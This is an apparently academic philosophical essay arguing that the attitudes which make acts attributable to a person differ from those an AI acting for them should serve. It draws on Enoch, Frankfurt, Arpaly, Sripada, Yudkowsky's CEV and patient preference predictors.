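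Conversely, someone who manages his own life skilfully but can't see moral considerations as reasons may be autonomous in Oshana's sense without being responsible for his acts. We might hesitate to blame him for a cruel remark, but that is no reason to let someone else choose his dentist.

Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, defends the opposing view that an autonomous person is a responsible one and that, other things being equal, the more autonomous a choice is, the more responsible the person is for it. As evidence, he points out that we think better or worse of people because of how they use their autonomy. But he distinguishes this esteem from respect for their right to choose as they see fit. Dan's friends may think less of him for racing while his tax return is unfinished, but he has the same right to race as he would if they admired him for it. So even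 if everyone with a right to decide is also a responsible agent, the features of a choice that earn credit or discredit need not affect whether others should defer to it.

Knutzen also doubts that the right is absolute. He takes up the philosopher Joel Feinberg's comparison with national sovereignty, and suggests that competent adults are entitled to a strong presumption against interference for their own good. A presumption allows exceptions, and it might be weaker for Tom than for Dan.

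### Sovereignty and non-alienation

The right to decide gives little guidance when a person can't decide. Enoch asks what doctors should do in five cases of this kind or close to it. Each patient will die without a blood transfusion. Two are Christian Scientists with deep religious objections to it, two are terrified of needles, and one has no objection.

He argues that there are two different concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is a matter of who has the final say. Non-alienation is a matter of whether a person's life fits their deep commitments. The patients differ as follows:

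| Patient | Would giving blood override a decision? | Would it violate a deep commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | yes | yes |
| Conscious anxious patient | yes | no |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | no | yes |
| Unconscious anxious patient | no | no |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | no | no |

Enoch thinks doctors may give blood to the last two patients. He is unsure about the others, but confident that giving it to the unconscious Christian Scientist is more troubling than giving it to the unconscious anxious man. Both would refuse if they were awake, and we can stipulate that both would accept if they were rational, so neither hypothetical answer explains the difference.

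He explains the difference with Frankfurt's idea of endorsement. The Christian Scientist wants her objection to move her and sees it as part of who she is, whereas the anxious man would typically like to lose his fear. Giving her a transfusion is therefore something like an assault on her self, while giving the anxious man one is not. If this is right, identification does matter to authority, at least when there is no decision to follow.

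What a person would have decided doesn't matter in the same way when they have made an actual decision. In another of Enoch's examples, his daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt at dinner. No deep commitment of his is at stake, and her refusal hardly stops him from living by his values. But he can insist that it is his body and his life, and if she still keeps the salt, she violates his autonomy, whatever he would have decided in other circumstances. Enoch thinks the importance of sovereignty varies and is greatest in matters like sex, where no claim about what someone would have agreed to can override a refusal.

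It may seem that hypothetical consent never does any work, even for an unconscious patient. Enoch sets out the objection in steps:

1. Doctors may give a patient blood because she would consent.
2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her fear of death.
3. If X holds because of Y, and Y holds because of Z, then X holds because of Z.
4. So doctors may give her blood because of her underlying reasons.
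5. So the fact that she would consent does no work.

Enoch accepts the argument through step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, yet its solubility may still best explain what it does in the body. Similarly, a patient might consent because she fears death, loves her children or wants to finish a paper, but her doctors may need to know only that she would consent. Enoch also points out that a patient's reasons need not be reasons for her doctor. A doctor who withholds blood from a Christian Scientist is acting on the fact that she would refuse it, not on Christian Science doctrine, which he may think is false.

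Enoch's reply shows how an informed wish could matter to what others may do for a person, even if the wish adds nothing to what is good for that person. It doesn't save Railton's account of a person's good, since clear liquids would help Lonnie whether or not his informed self wanted him to drink them. The reply works best for conditions like "if she were conscious" or "if he knew about the bridge", and less well for "if he were rational", because applying that condition may already require judging which reasons are good ones.

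Deep commitments and hypothetical choices can also conflict. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as committed as any other but weak-willed, and who would have given in and asked for a blood transfusion if he had been awake and facing death. His commitments count against the transfusion, but his hypothetical choice counts in favour of it. Enoch finds no clear answer and suspects that both matter. If the man is awake and actually asks for blood, Enoch is sure that the doctors should give it, though he allows that this may be partly because the man has such good reasons to live.

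Most of these cases would fit a simple rule of following a person's actual decision if there is one, and their deep commitments otherwise. Enoch doesn't propose this rule, and he thinks other considerations may sometimes outweigh both concerns. But if anything like this rule is correct, the unity claim is false, because no single kind of attitude determines T. A decision can put even a disowned desire into T, and a deep commitment belongs in T when the person hasn't decided.

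A defender of unity might answer that the right to decide is based on welfare. Enoch (2022), in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, assumes that an autonomous life is, other things being equal, a better life. Dan may then gain something from making his own choice even when he chooses badly. But if this gain were the whole basis of his right, he would lose the right whenever a choice was bad enough to outweigh the gain, and those are the choices for which he is most likely to need the right.

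### Fred's refusal and the genie

Yudkowsky comes close to accepting a person's right to decide in dealings between human beings. If a hypothetical person, Fred, has heard an argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it". He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as letting parents decide for their children.

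Yudkowsky's reasons differ from Enoch's. He thinks that people are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and that evolution has left us too eager to interfere with others for their own good. Neither reason would apply to a reliable AI with no urge to meddle. Sovereignty doesn't depend on such failings. Even if the daughter who withholds the salt is a cardiologist, is right about her father's heart and has no desire to control him, the decision about the salt is still his.

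To show why an AI needs different precautions, Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie. The genie tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, but Fred orders it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky doubts there is much moral difference between killing someone with a gift like this and shooting him. Fred comes from a remote society and can't understand what he is asking for, so whoever gave him the genie can't escape blame by saying that he asked for it.

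This is a good reason not to build a machine that grants every wish after a warning, but a weaker reason to build one that does what a wiser Fred would want while the actual Fred objects. Refusing a fatal wish leaves Fred where he was, whereas granting a different wish in its place takes the decision away from him.

CEV partly reflects this difference, because Yudkowsky makes it harder to require something based on extrapolated wishes than to prevent it. He supposes there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. This still lets extrapolated people veto what actual people do, whereas sovereignty would give the veto to actual people.

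Enoch also argues that idealised attitudes can replace actual ones only if the reason for idealising is compatible with the reason for caring about the actual attitudes. If an AI should follow Fred's wishes because they show what he is deeply committed to, it makes sense to correct his mistakes, since mistakes can hide his commitments. If it should follow his wishes because the choice is his, what a better-informed Fred would choose can't replace what Fred chooses. The case for CEV is therefore much stronger if it rests on non-alienation.

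Enoch imagines a dictatorship that suits the deep commitments of everyone it governs but gives them no say. He accepts that this fit would count in its favour but objects that it would still be a dictatorship. An AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would face the same objection even if it never made a mistake. Yudkowsky could answer that CEV leaves options open where people's future decisions are hard to predict, and that people who care about having a say would presumably still care if they knew more. Carrying out their extrapolated volition would then mean letting them decide. This is a substantial reply, but it makes a person's say depend on what their extrapolated self would want, so someone whose extrapolated self no longer cared about having a say would lose it.

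### Predicting a patient's wishes

Many hospital patients, like Enoch's unconscious ones, cannot decide for themselves, so somebody else has to. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two widely recognised standards for doing so. "Substituted judgment" means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while "best interests" means choosing what most benefits the patient overall. Medicine therefore already treats authority and interests as different guides, although both standards give weight to the patient's preferences.

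Relatives often predict a patient's treatment preferences badly. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical tool, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about hypothetical treatments and use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that a decision should reflect the patient's own values, not those of people who resemble her.

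In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that addresses this objection. They would fine-tune a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, questionnaires, health records or social media posts. The model would then predict how she would want her doctors to treat her.

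Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer their critics and define what the tool should find. They want the treatment-relevant preferences or values that patients most likely "held or endorsed" when they were last autonomous. They also speak of predicting what a patient would choose if she had capacity. For most patients, these descriptions will probably lead to the same treatment. For some of Enoch's patients, they don't:

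- The anxious man held a preference against needles but didn't endorse it, and he would have refused the transfusion.
- The weak-willed Christian Scientist held and endorsed an objection to blood, but he would have asked for it in the end.

A designer therefore has to choose among a preference the person holds, one they endorse, and a choice they would make hypothetically. Better predictions don't settle which to use. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. More accurate predictions help answer the question but don't help establish the moral claim.

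The proposed test of the tool also favours the attitudes people state. Earp and colleagues would ask competent people about hypothetical treatments and compare their answers with the predictions. They report that other researchers have built a similar prototype with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which is about as good as human surrogates or better. But a predictor could score perfectly on such a test while predicting "no transfusion" for both the Christian Scientist and the anxious man, without showing that one refusal is deep and the other is not.

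Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, say that respecting a patient's former autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment in a coma even if nobody knows exactly why. This is persuasive in Grandpa's case, but a doctor can't tell the anxious man's refusal from the Christian Scientist's without knowing something about why each would refuse. Earp and colleagues' better answer is that a model could cite evidence for its prediction, such as an old email in which a patient says he would never want to live on after a severe stroke, and people could judge how much it matters. An email in which the anxious man called his fear of needles ridiculous would be useful for the same reason.

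According to Earp and colleagues, Sharadin argues in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can greatly affect a model's performance. If so, it may be hard to ask a model what a patient endorsed and be sure that it hasn't instead predicted what she would have said under pressure.

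Even a prediction of the right attitude wouldn't be a decision. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that the tool could instead draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she still has capacity. By approving it, she would exercise her own authority. Doctors would later follow the directive because she had approved it, so they would no longer have to rely on the model's accuracy.

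### An assistant that can ask

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf "in line with the user's expectations". This standard doesn't settle cases where those expectations conflict. Dan expects his assistant to book the race when he tells it to, but he might also expect it to remember that he thinks the tax return matters more. Gabriel and colleagues also argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, so a user's authority has limits even when the user's decision is clear.

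An assistant can usually ask its user before acting. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. An assistant that acts on a correct prediction of what its user would approve can wrong him in the same way, and the easier it is to ask, the less excuse it has for relying on the prediction.

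An AI can't ask about everything, though, and following an instruction always involves some interpretation. Enoch describes a composer who seems to have written a wrong note in her score. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty, because she presumably meant to write something else. But if she is there and insists that the note is right, nobody can claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. Fred's request for box A is similar. If he can't be reached, an assistant can give him box B on the assumption that he wants the diamond. But if he knows where the diamond is and still asks for box A, the assistant should give him box A.

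Sometimes a person's decisions conflict. Suppose Dan tells his assistant on Monday not to book any races until he has filed his tax return, even if he begs. On Sunday he begs. He had a right to give both instructions, so that right alone doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow. If the latest instruction always wins, nobody can use an assistant to hold themselves to a plan. If people can make some instructions slow to cancel, say by requiring a day's notice, the unwilling addict could use such an instruction to keep the drug out of reach. The assistant would then be acting on his second-order volition, but that volition would have authority because he had made it an instruction.

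## Whether people are to blame for attitudes they reject

When the unwilling addict tells his assistant to keep the drug out of reach, he is asking for help against a motive he rejects. On Frankfurt's account, the craving isn't truly his own. But we often blame people for acting on motives they reject. A man who has screamed at his daughter may say he doesn't know what got into him, and she may believe him and still expect an apology.

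If she is right to expect one, the unity claim faces a serious problem. A, the set of attitudes that make acts attributable to a person, would then include some that the person disowns. It would be wider than any plausible value target, because an AI acting for someone shouldn't normally promote what that person is trying to get rid of. Identification would fail as a licence, since the AI shouldn't promote everything in A. It might still serve as a filter, but it would let through many of the motives designers wanted it to stop.

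Some disowned motives excuse people. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* quotes Josh Hanagarne, a librarian with Tourette's syndrome, who thought of the condition as a parasite and named it Misty. Nobody should blame him for a tic. The disagreement is about motives that are more like ordinary feelings than like tics.

### Resentment, hatred and sympathy

The philosopher David Velleman describes one such motive in "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), in a passage Arpaly quotes at length. The speaker meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand comments provoke him, his replies get louder and sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had grown into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision made his remarks hurtful. His own desires caused the decision, and he wasn't under any compulsion.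 But he doesn't think he made it, and he concludes that "it was my resentment speaking, not I".

Velleman thinks the outburst falls short of full-fledged action, but the friend still has a complaint. As Arpaly points out, common sense blames the speaker for his rudeness, and Velleman doesn't deny that the speaker is morally responsible. *Agency and Alienation*, a critique of Velleman's paper, gives a reason to think the resentment is the speaker's own. Someone swayed by feelings she regrets still "admits her own motivations even if she does not approve of them". The paper contrasts this with anarchic hand syndrome, in which a brain injury makes a person's hand move against her will and none of her desires or emotions explains the movement.

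So the resentment seems to belong in A, but an AI shouldn't promote it. Suppose the speaker has an assistant that handles his messages and has noticed him growing colder towards his friend. On the morning of the meeting, the assistant could send the friend a curt note ending the friendship. That would carry out a decision the speaker doesn't know he has made, when he is setting out to do the opposite. But the assistant could reasonably tell him what it has noticed, and he might find that he does want to end the friendship.

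The speaker hadn't noticed his resentment, but Arpaly also considers people who know about a motive and fight it. She imagines a woman who confesses that Asian people utterly disgust her, but says she is doing her best to control it. Arpaly thinks the woman's attitude is far better than wholehearted hatred, but agrees with her that she could be a better person. Arpaly thinks that if the woman lashes out at someone out of this hatred, she is to blame, however hard she has tried to get rid of it.

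Arpaly's reason is that some motives conflict with morality in themselves, whereas hunger and sexual desire conflict with it only in the wrong circumstances. Someone who takes your chocolate can plead that he hasn't eaten for a day, but not that he hasn't seen anyone in pain for a day. Arpaly adds that others shouldn't always blame a blameworthy person. Tormenting a woman who is already trying to change may be cruel, and may make her defensive and less likely to succeed.

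T, the set of attitudes that should direct an AI acting for this woman, leaves other people's claims aside, so the fact that an AI shouldn't help her hurt anyone doesn't settle whether her hatred belongs in T. Suppose she asks an AI to find her a flat, and two are equally good except that one is on a street where she would rarely meet anyone Asian. Her choice makes no difference to anybody else, and on Heathwood's theory that street might even be slightly better for her, because she would feel the unpleasant disgust less often. She could still fairly complain if the AI chose it for that reason, because she has spent years trying not to live by her disgust and the AI would be arranging her life around it. Her hatred therefore belongs in A but not in T.

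Huckleberry Finn is a counterexample to the rule, suggested by these two cases, that an AI should ignore whatever a person disowns. Huck, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't bring himself to do it. He gets rid of them by leading them to think his father is on board with smallpox. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

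Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck Finn's case "inverse akrasia". Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse kind a person does the right thing while sincerely judging it to be wrong. Huck seems to deserve praise for protecting Jim, although no higher-order volition or considered judgement of his supports doing so. Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on how well an act's motives are integrated into the person's whole personality. Motives are better integrated the deeper they are and the less they conflict with the person's other deep attitudes.

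Huck protects Jim because he has come to care about him. That is a good reason to protect someone, even if Huck can't see that it is, so he doesn't do right by luck. This answers the possible reply that Huck is merely blameless because he doesn't know that he is doing right.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, particularly its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett draw from it. This matters less for the unity claim than for understanding Twain, because the claim is about every possible person, and a boy who fits Arpaly and Schroeder's description is clearly possible. His sympathy for Jim would belong in A and, unlike Ruth's disgust, is something an AI acting for him should very plausibly promote.

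### Sripada's account of self-expression

A deep self theory can explain why Huck is praiseworthy only if it drops the requirement that people endorse their motives. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a family of views on which a person's real self includes their true values and cares, even those they haven't endorsed or don't know about. Chandra Sripada's 2016 self-expression account is a detailed version.

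Sripada holds that the deep self consists of a person's cares. In *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, he defines caring by its emotional, judgemental, motivational and commitmental effects. A woman who cares about her garden is happy when it thrives and sad when frost kills the roses. She tends to judge that there are reasons to look after it, and she wants it to do well for its own sake. She also wants to go on caring about it, and would feel a loss if she stopped.

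A state with all these effects is a care, whatever the person thinks of it, so people can be wrong about what they care about. In an example Sripada adapts from Watson, a man with a puritanical upbringing may think that he cares about sexual propriety when he really cares about pleasing his family and his church.

Sripada then explains when an act expresses a care. The care must push in favour of the act, with sufficient strength, during the mental process that produces it, which can be quick and unconscious. Merely causing the act isn't enough. A father whose son is missing in Afghanistan may worry until his head aches and then take an aspirin. In a sense he takes it because he loves his son, but taking it doesn't express that love. Huck's lie does express his care for Jim, because that care pushed him towards lying even though he still judged that he should give Jim up.

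Sripada allows a person's cares to be bad, and to conflict with each other. He also holds that an act expresses the person if it expresses any one of their cares. He describes a woman who is devoted to her husband but flirts with a colleague because she is vain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her vanity favours flirting with a strength of 3 and her devotion opposes it with a strength of 8. A test that added up all her cares would give

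3 − 8 = −5,

and the flirting would not express her. Sripada's test looks at each care separately. If a strength of 2 is sufficient, her vanity passes by itself, the flirting is fully hers, and she is responsible for it.

A theory of blame is better if it separates weakness of will from compulsion. A dieter who gives in and eats a cake may be expressing her self-indulgence, which is a flaw but still part of her, whereas someone who acts from a true compulsion expresses no part of herself. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* explains that early deep self theorists tended to treat the two alike, which made their theories seem to excuse weakness of will. Sceptics know that they often give in to temptation, and they don't think this excuses them.

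On Sripada's account, we can blame the married woman for flirting because it reveals something about her, and one care is enough for that. Relying on a single care helps with blame but makes the account worse for choosing a target, because someone acting on her behalf needs to know what to do when her cares conflict. An assistant that served any care strong enough to pass Sripada's test would have a reason to arrange lunches with the colleague as well as dinners with her husband. It could instead add up her cares, and would then arrange only the dinners. But Sripada rejects adding them up as a test of responsibility, because it would excuse the flirting.

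His account also makes a weak filter. It excludes tics, phobias and cravings that have no basis in what a person cares about, but admits vanity, jealousy and spite whenever they come from something the person does care about, such as outshining everyone else. Frankfurt's filter would exclude these motives in anyone who disowned them, but it would also exclude Huck's sympathy.

Sripada's treatment of addiction is harder to justify. The unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, so taking a drug that gives him pleasure seems to express one of his cares. Sripada answers that the addict cares far more about his health and relationships. But the married woman cares far more about her marriage than about admiration, and Sripada still holds her responsible for flirting. He could add that the addict's craving would have led him to take the drug even if he had cared nothing for pleasure, whereas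 the woman wouldn't have flirted without her vanity. That seems right, but it makes responsibility depend on what would have happened otherwise, and Sripada wants it to depend only on what actually led to the act.

If part of Ruth values her contempt and wants to keep it, lashing out expresses something she cares about, and she is responsible for it. If her disgust is more like an irrational fear of house spiders, which Sripada says need not express the self, she is not responsible for acting on it. Arpaly would blame her in both cases.

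### Failing to keep watch on oneself

A defender of unity can try to keep A narrow by saying that people are only indirectly responsible for what their disowned motives lead them to do. Velleman suggests this in a footnote that Arpaly reports. He thinks the speaker has a duty to be vigilant about "unconsidered intentions" and keep them under control. On this view, the speaker is to blame for letting himself get into such a state, not for the yelling itself. The resentment can stay outside A because the failure to keep watch was his own.

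Arpaly agrees that this is sometimes the right explanation. If a man knows that a large espresso or a missed dose of lithium makes him irritable, and he shouts at a friend because he didn't bother to keep track, his fault may well be negligence. Even without an obvious cause, he might have been able to notice his temper rising and count to ten.

In other cases, no precaution was available. Someone who has never felt a powerful aggressive urge may be screaming before she notices that she has one. Others take every precaution they can think of and still fail to control themselves. We often blame these people too, even though it is hard to say what they should have done differently.

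The defender could say that such people are to blame for not building better characters earlier. Arpaly replies that few of us have that much control over our characters. She mentions Mr Tucker, a character in Christopher Buckley's satire *The White House Mess*, who knows that working in the White House will turn him into a jerk and takes the job anyway. Tucker is directly responsible for what he becomes, but most people are not like him. Much of a person's character is formed before she is old enough to think about changing it. After that, she can seldom predict how a job, a marriage or a group of friends will affect it.

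If Ruth is blameworthy because she acted from racial hatred, she is blameworthy however closely she was watching herself.

Arpaly's best objection is about praise. Suppose the speaker's grievances concerned his friend's increasingly immoral behaviour, which he had been playing down to himself. When he finally breaks off the friendship, we might say "good for you", even if it would have been better to do it sooner and more calmly. A duty of vigilance can't explain this praise, because he did the right thing only by failing in that duty. Nor can it explain our praise for Huck, who might have turned Jim in if he had kept a careful watch on the motive he disapproved of.

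The defender might say that praise and blame work differently. OUPblog discusses why people sometimes reduce blame without reducing praise to match, and mentions the harsh treatment that tends to come with blame as a possible reason. Perhaps we call Huck praiseworthy because we lose little by being generous. But when people admire Huck, they seem to be responding to how much he cares about Jim, which indirect responsibility leaves out.

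Arpaly claims only that defenders of the indirect account need to argue for it, not that it must fail. If they succeeded, Ruth's hatred would stay outside A, but Huck's sympathy would too.

### A separate theory for the target

A designer might answer that an AI's target has nothing to do with blame. Even if Sripada is right about responsibility, the AI could use a narrower theory, such as Frankfurt's, to decide which wishes to serve. This position is coherent and would keep Ruth's disgust out of the target.

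But it implies the separation claim, since it bases A and T on different attitudes. It also rules out the argument from responsibility. Much of the appeal of endorsement came from examples, such as Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, in which it seemed to settle who was responsible. If people are responsible for many acts that they don't endorse, those examples no longer show that endorsement marks what is truly a person's own. A designer then needs another reason to use endorsement as a filter.

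A theory of identification can be hard to test once it is separated from responsibility, as Arpaly shows in discussing Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrifices his daughter to help his army. Frankfurt writes that Agamemnon betrays a part of himself and, in a sense, no longer exists afterwards. Velleman denies that Agamemnon destroys himself as an agent. Neither means that the king who returns can't be punished or has lost his property, so Arpaly asks what exactly they disagree about.

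A designer can at least say that the narrower theory is for picking out the wishes an AI should serve. But we then have to test it against cases in which one person acts for another. If Agamemnon had left instructions for running his household, his servants should have kept following them after the sacrifice, however divided he was. Frankfurt's remark might still be true in some sense, but it would not help the servants decide what to do.

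Some narrow theories would also exclude far too much. Arpaly quotes the philosopher Laura Ekstrom, who suggests that people act autonomously only when they have critically evaluated their motives against what they think is good, formed them without coercion, and made them cohere with their other attitudes. Ekstrom admits that this would be far too strict as a theory of responsibility, and it would also be too strict for an AI's value target. *Agency and Alienation* describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening newspaper before catching her bus home. She barely deliberates and expresses no deeply held values, but an AI assistant should still buy the newspaper for her if she asked.

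A new defence of endorsement could start from a person's complaint that they never wanted to want something, or from the value of a life that fits their deep commitments. It could also appeal to welfare, because Arpaly suggests that some of these theories might really be about peace of mind or the good life. None of these reasons supports a general rule against serving attitudes people disown. Peace of mind gives Ruth a reason to get rid of her disgust, but it gives Lynn, who doesn't want to be a lesbian, a reason to stop fighting her desires. The designer can't appeal to patients' rights either, since Arpaly found no direct link between these theories and medical competence.

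### What a filter would take from Huck

Endorsement works particularly badly as a filter for Huck. To set Jim's claims aside, suppose Jim is free, nobody can recapture him, and he has plenty of other friends. Huck has an AI assistant that manages his time and letters. He loves seeing Jim more than anything, but he still believes a respectable boy shouldn't see him, and he wishes he didn't want to. If the assistant filtered Huck's attitudes by endorsement, it would leave Jim's letters unanswered and fill Huck's afternoons with Sunday school. Huck would lose what may be the best thing in his life, and the assistant would discard the attitude for which he most deserves credit.

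Extrapolating what Huck would want might make this worse. Yudkowsky excluded Fred's hatred of Steve partly because Fred hoped to become someone who doesn't hate. Huck hopes to become someone who would have turned Jim in, so an AI that made him more like the person he wished he were would remove his sympathy for Jim. As in Marta's case, giving him better information first might prevent this, but only if his hope rests on a factual mistake.

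Ruth and Huck each have a strong feeling about other people that goes against their sincere moral convictions. A rule that leaves out disowned attitudes would rightly exclude Ruth's disgust, but it would wrongly exclude Huck's feeling too. A rule that serves whatever people care about would rightly include Huck's feeling, but it would also include Ruth's disgust if that is among her cares. Arpaly and Schroeder's idea of integration doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the feelings could be equally deep and conflict equally with the rest of each person's attitudes.

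The obvious difference is that Ruth's convictions are right and Huck's are wrong. An AI that used this difference would be relying on a moral judgement that a theory of identification doesn't supply. Designers could easily miss this. Research by Newman, Knobe and Bloom, described on OUPblog, suggests that people's prior moral views affect which attitudes they take to show who someone really is. A designer who felt sure that Huck's sympathy showed who he really was, and that Ruth's disgust didn't show who she really was, might just be approving of the sympathy and disapproving of the disgust.

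The unity claim therefore fails whether A is wide or narrow. If A includes every attitude for which people deserve praise or blame, it includes Ruth's hatred, which doesn't belong in T. If A includes only the attitudes people endorse, it leaves out Huck's sympathy, which belongs in T.

An AI doesn't have to settle all of this by itself when it can ask. Huck's assistant could tell him that Jim has written again and ask whether he wants to reply, instead of ignoring Jim's letters. Huck might say he knows he shouldn't, and then ask it to send Jim an answer anyway.

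## Whether a test for past acts can guide acts not yet done

To decide whether Huck deserves praise for his lie, we need to know about one past act and the attitude behind it. But his assistant must decide what to do about letters Jim hasn't sent yet and invitations Huck has never thought about.

On a theory of identification, an act *a* is attributable to a person *S* if

*S* did *a*, and *a* expressed some attitude *m* that belongs to A.

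The answer is usually yes or no, and it concerns something that has happened. A value target has to supply comparisons of the form

*x* ≽ *y*,

meaning that *x* is at least as good a thing to do for *S* as *y*. It needs them for a huge number of pairs, most of which *S* has never considered.

A designer could try applying the test for attributability in advance by asking whether each option would express an attitude in A if the person took it. This would rule out some options. But any option that the person could choose for the sake of something they stand behind will pass, so several will often remain, and the test gives no way to choose among them.

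The test is also awkward to apply when someone else acts. If an AI accepts a job on a woman's behalf without instructions from her, her attitudes haven't moved her to act. The AI can only ask how well the job fits her attitudes, and it may fit some well and others badly.

### Two engineers and two job offers

Carla and Yusuf are engineers with young children, and both wholeheartedly endorse family life and their careers. Two years ago, each turned down a promotion for their children's sake because it would have meant constant travel. Last year, each missed a family holiday to finish a bridge they had spent years designing. On every theory discussed so far, these acts are attributable to Carla and Yusuf for the same reasons.

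Now each engineer has two job offers, one near home and one abroad. Both engineers are on a long flight, the offers expire at midnight, and each has an AI with permission to accept a job but no instructions about which one.

In this invented example, each option has a score from 0 to 10 for family life and another for career. Carla gives family a weight of 0.7 and career 0.3, while Yusuf gives family 0.4 and career 0.6.

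| Option | Family | Career | Carla's total | Yusuf's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old job | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Take the promotion | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Go on the holiday | 7 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Finish the bridge | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| New job near home | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| New job abroad | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Their weights favour the same choice in both past cases, but Carla's AI should accept the job near home and Yusuf's the job abroad. If *w* is the weight on family, an option with family score *f* and career score *c* is worth

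*w* · *f* + (1 − *w*) · *c*.

Turning down the promotion shows that *w* is above 2/7 (about 0.29), and missing the holiday shows that it is below 0.8. The job near home is better only if *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57). From the two past choices, an AI could infer only that *w* is between 0.29 and 0.8, so it couldn't tell which job to accept.

Even these bounds come from what the engineers gave up in each case, not from the verdict that an act was Carla's own. That verdict would be the same whether her weight on family was 0.3 or 0.75.

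A longer record of choices would narrow the range, but only if we also made assumptions like the formula above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. This person may like apples more than oranges, but the purchases fit equally well with a bizarre set of preferences that gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Listing all of a person's comparisons between possible futures wouldn't help much either, because the list would be enormous and give little guidance about new choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think we need to know why people have their preferences to predict how those preferences extend to new options in ways they would endorse.

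### How far a person's own ranking extends

A defender of identification can reply that the example leaves out the all-things-considered judgements and the ranking of outcomes that Watson's theory includes. Carla and Yusuf rank family and career differently, so a full description of their values would distinguish them even though the verdicts about their past acts don't.

This is a good reply, and Watson's ranking isn't limited to things people already want. He points out that people often form values about alternatives they had not wanted before.

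But Watson needs only a small part of such a ranking for his purpose. To call a kleptomaniac's theft unfree, he needs to know how the man judged stealing on that occasion, but not which of two careers the man thinks would suit him.

Carla's existing values are enough to settle some new choices. A third offer that scored 9 for both family and career would beat the other two whatever her weights were. But suppose moving abroad would mean her children grew up speaking to their grandparents in a second language. Carla has never asked herself whether this matters, so her values don't yet give it any weight, not even zero. If she has to form a value before there is a judgement to follow, an AI that supplies the weight is predicting the result of thinking she hasn't done.

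Conflicts between familiar values can also leave gaps. Suppose Carla's weight on family isn't exactly 0.7, and she could truthfully say only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Her judgements about the promotion and the holiday are still definite, because every weight in this range supports them. But the range includes 0.57, the approximate weight at which the two new jobs are equally good, so she doesn't rank either above the other. The job near home is worth between 6.5 and 7.1 to her, and the job abroad between 6.2 and 7.0.

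Carla may not think the jobs are equally good. If she did, a slightly higher salary for one would decide the matter, but it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and suggest, among other things, representing an option's value by an interval instead of a single number. This would at least let the AI detect that her values don't settle the choice.

Watson can accept such gaps. He suspects that having more than one standpoint amounts to having none when a person is divided enough, but Carla is far less divided than that. She could freely take either job. But her AI has to act before midnight, and letting both offers lapse might be worse for her than accepting either.

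### From actual attitudes to hypothetical ones

The obvious way to fill the gap is to ask what Carla would judge if she knew more and thought longer. That question is about hypothetical attitudes, while blame concerns the attitudes a person actually had.

When Yusuf's wife blames him for missing the holiday, she is responding to what he cared about last summer. A week alone with his son might have made him ashamed to stay behind, but he didn't have that week, so his decision didn't express that shame. Similarly, we don't give a callous man credit for the kindness he would have shown after a better upbringing. An AI that extrapolates a person's wishes relies on the kind of hypothetical attitude that we set aside when we blame or credit people.

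A theory of identification describes how a person relates to attitudes in their own mind. An extrapolated Carla might endorse her attitudes wholeheartedly, which would make them hers on Frankfurt's theory. Her endorsement wouldn't show that they were the actual Carla's, because Frankfurt's conditions apply to the attitudes of one person and don't connect that person to a hypothetical counterpart.

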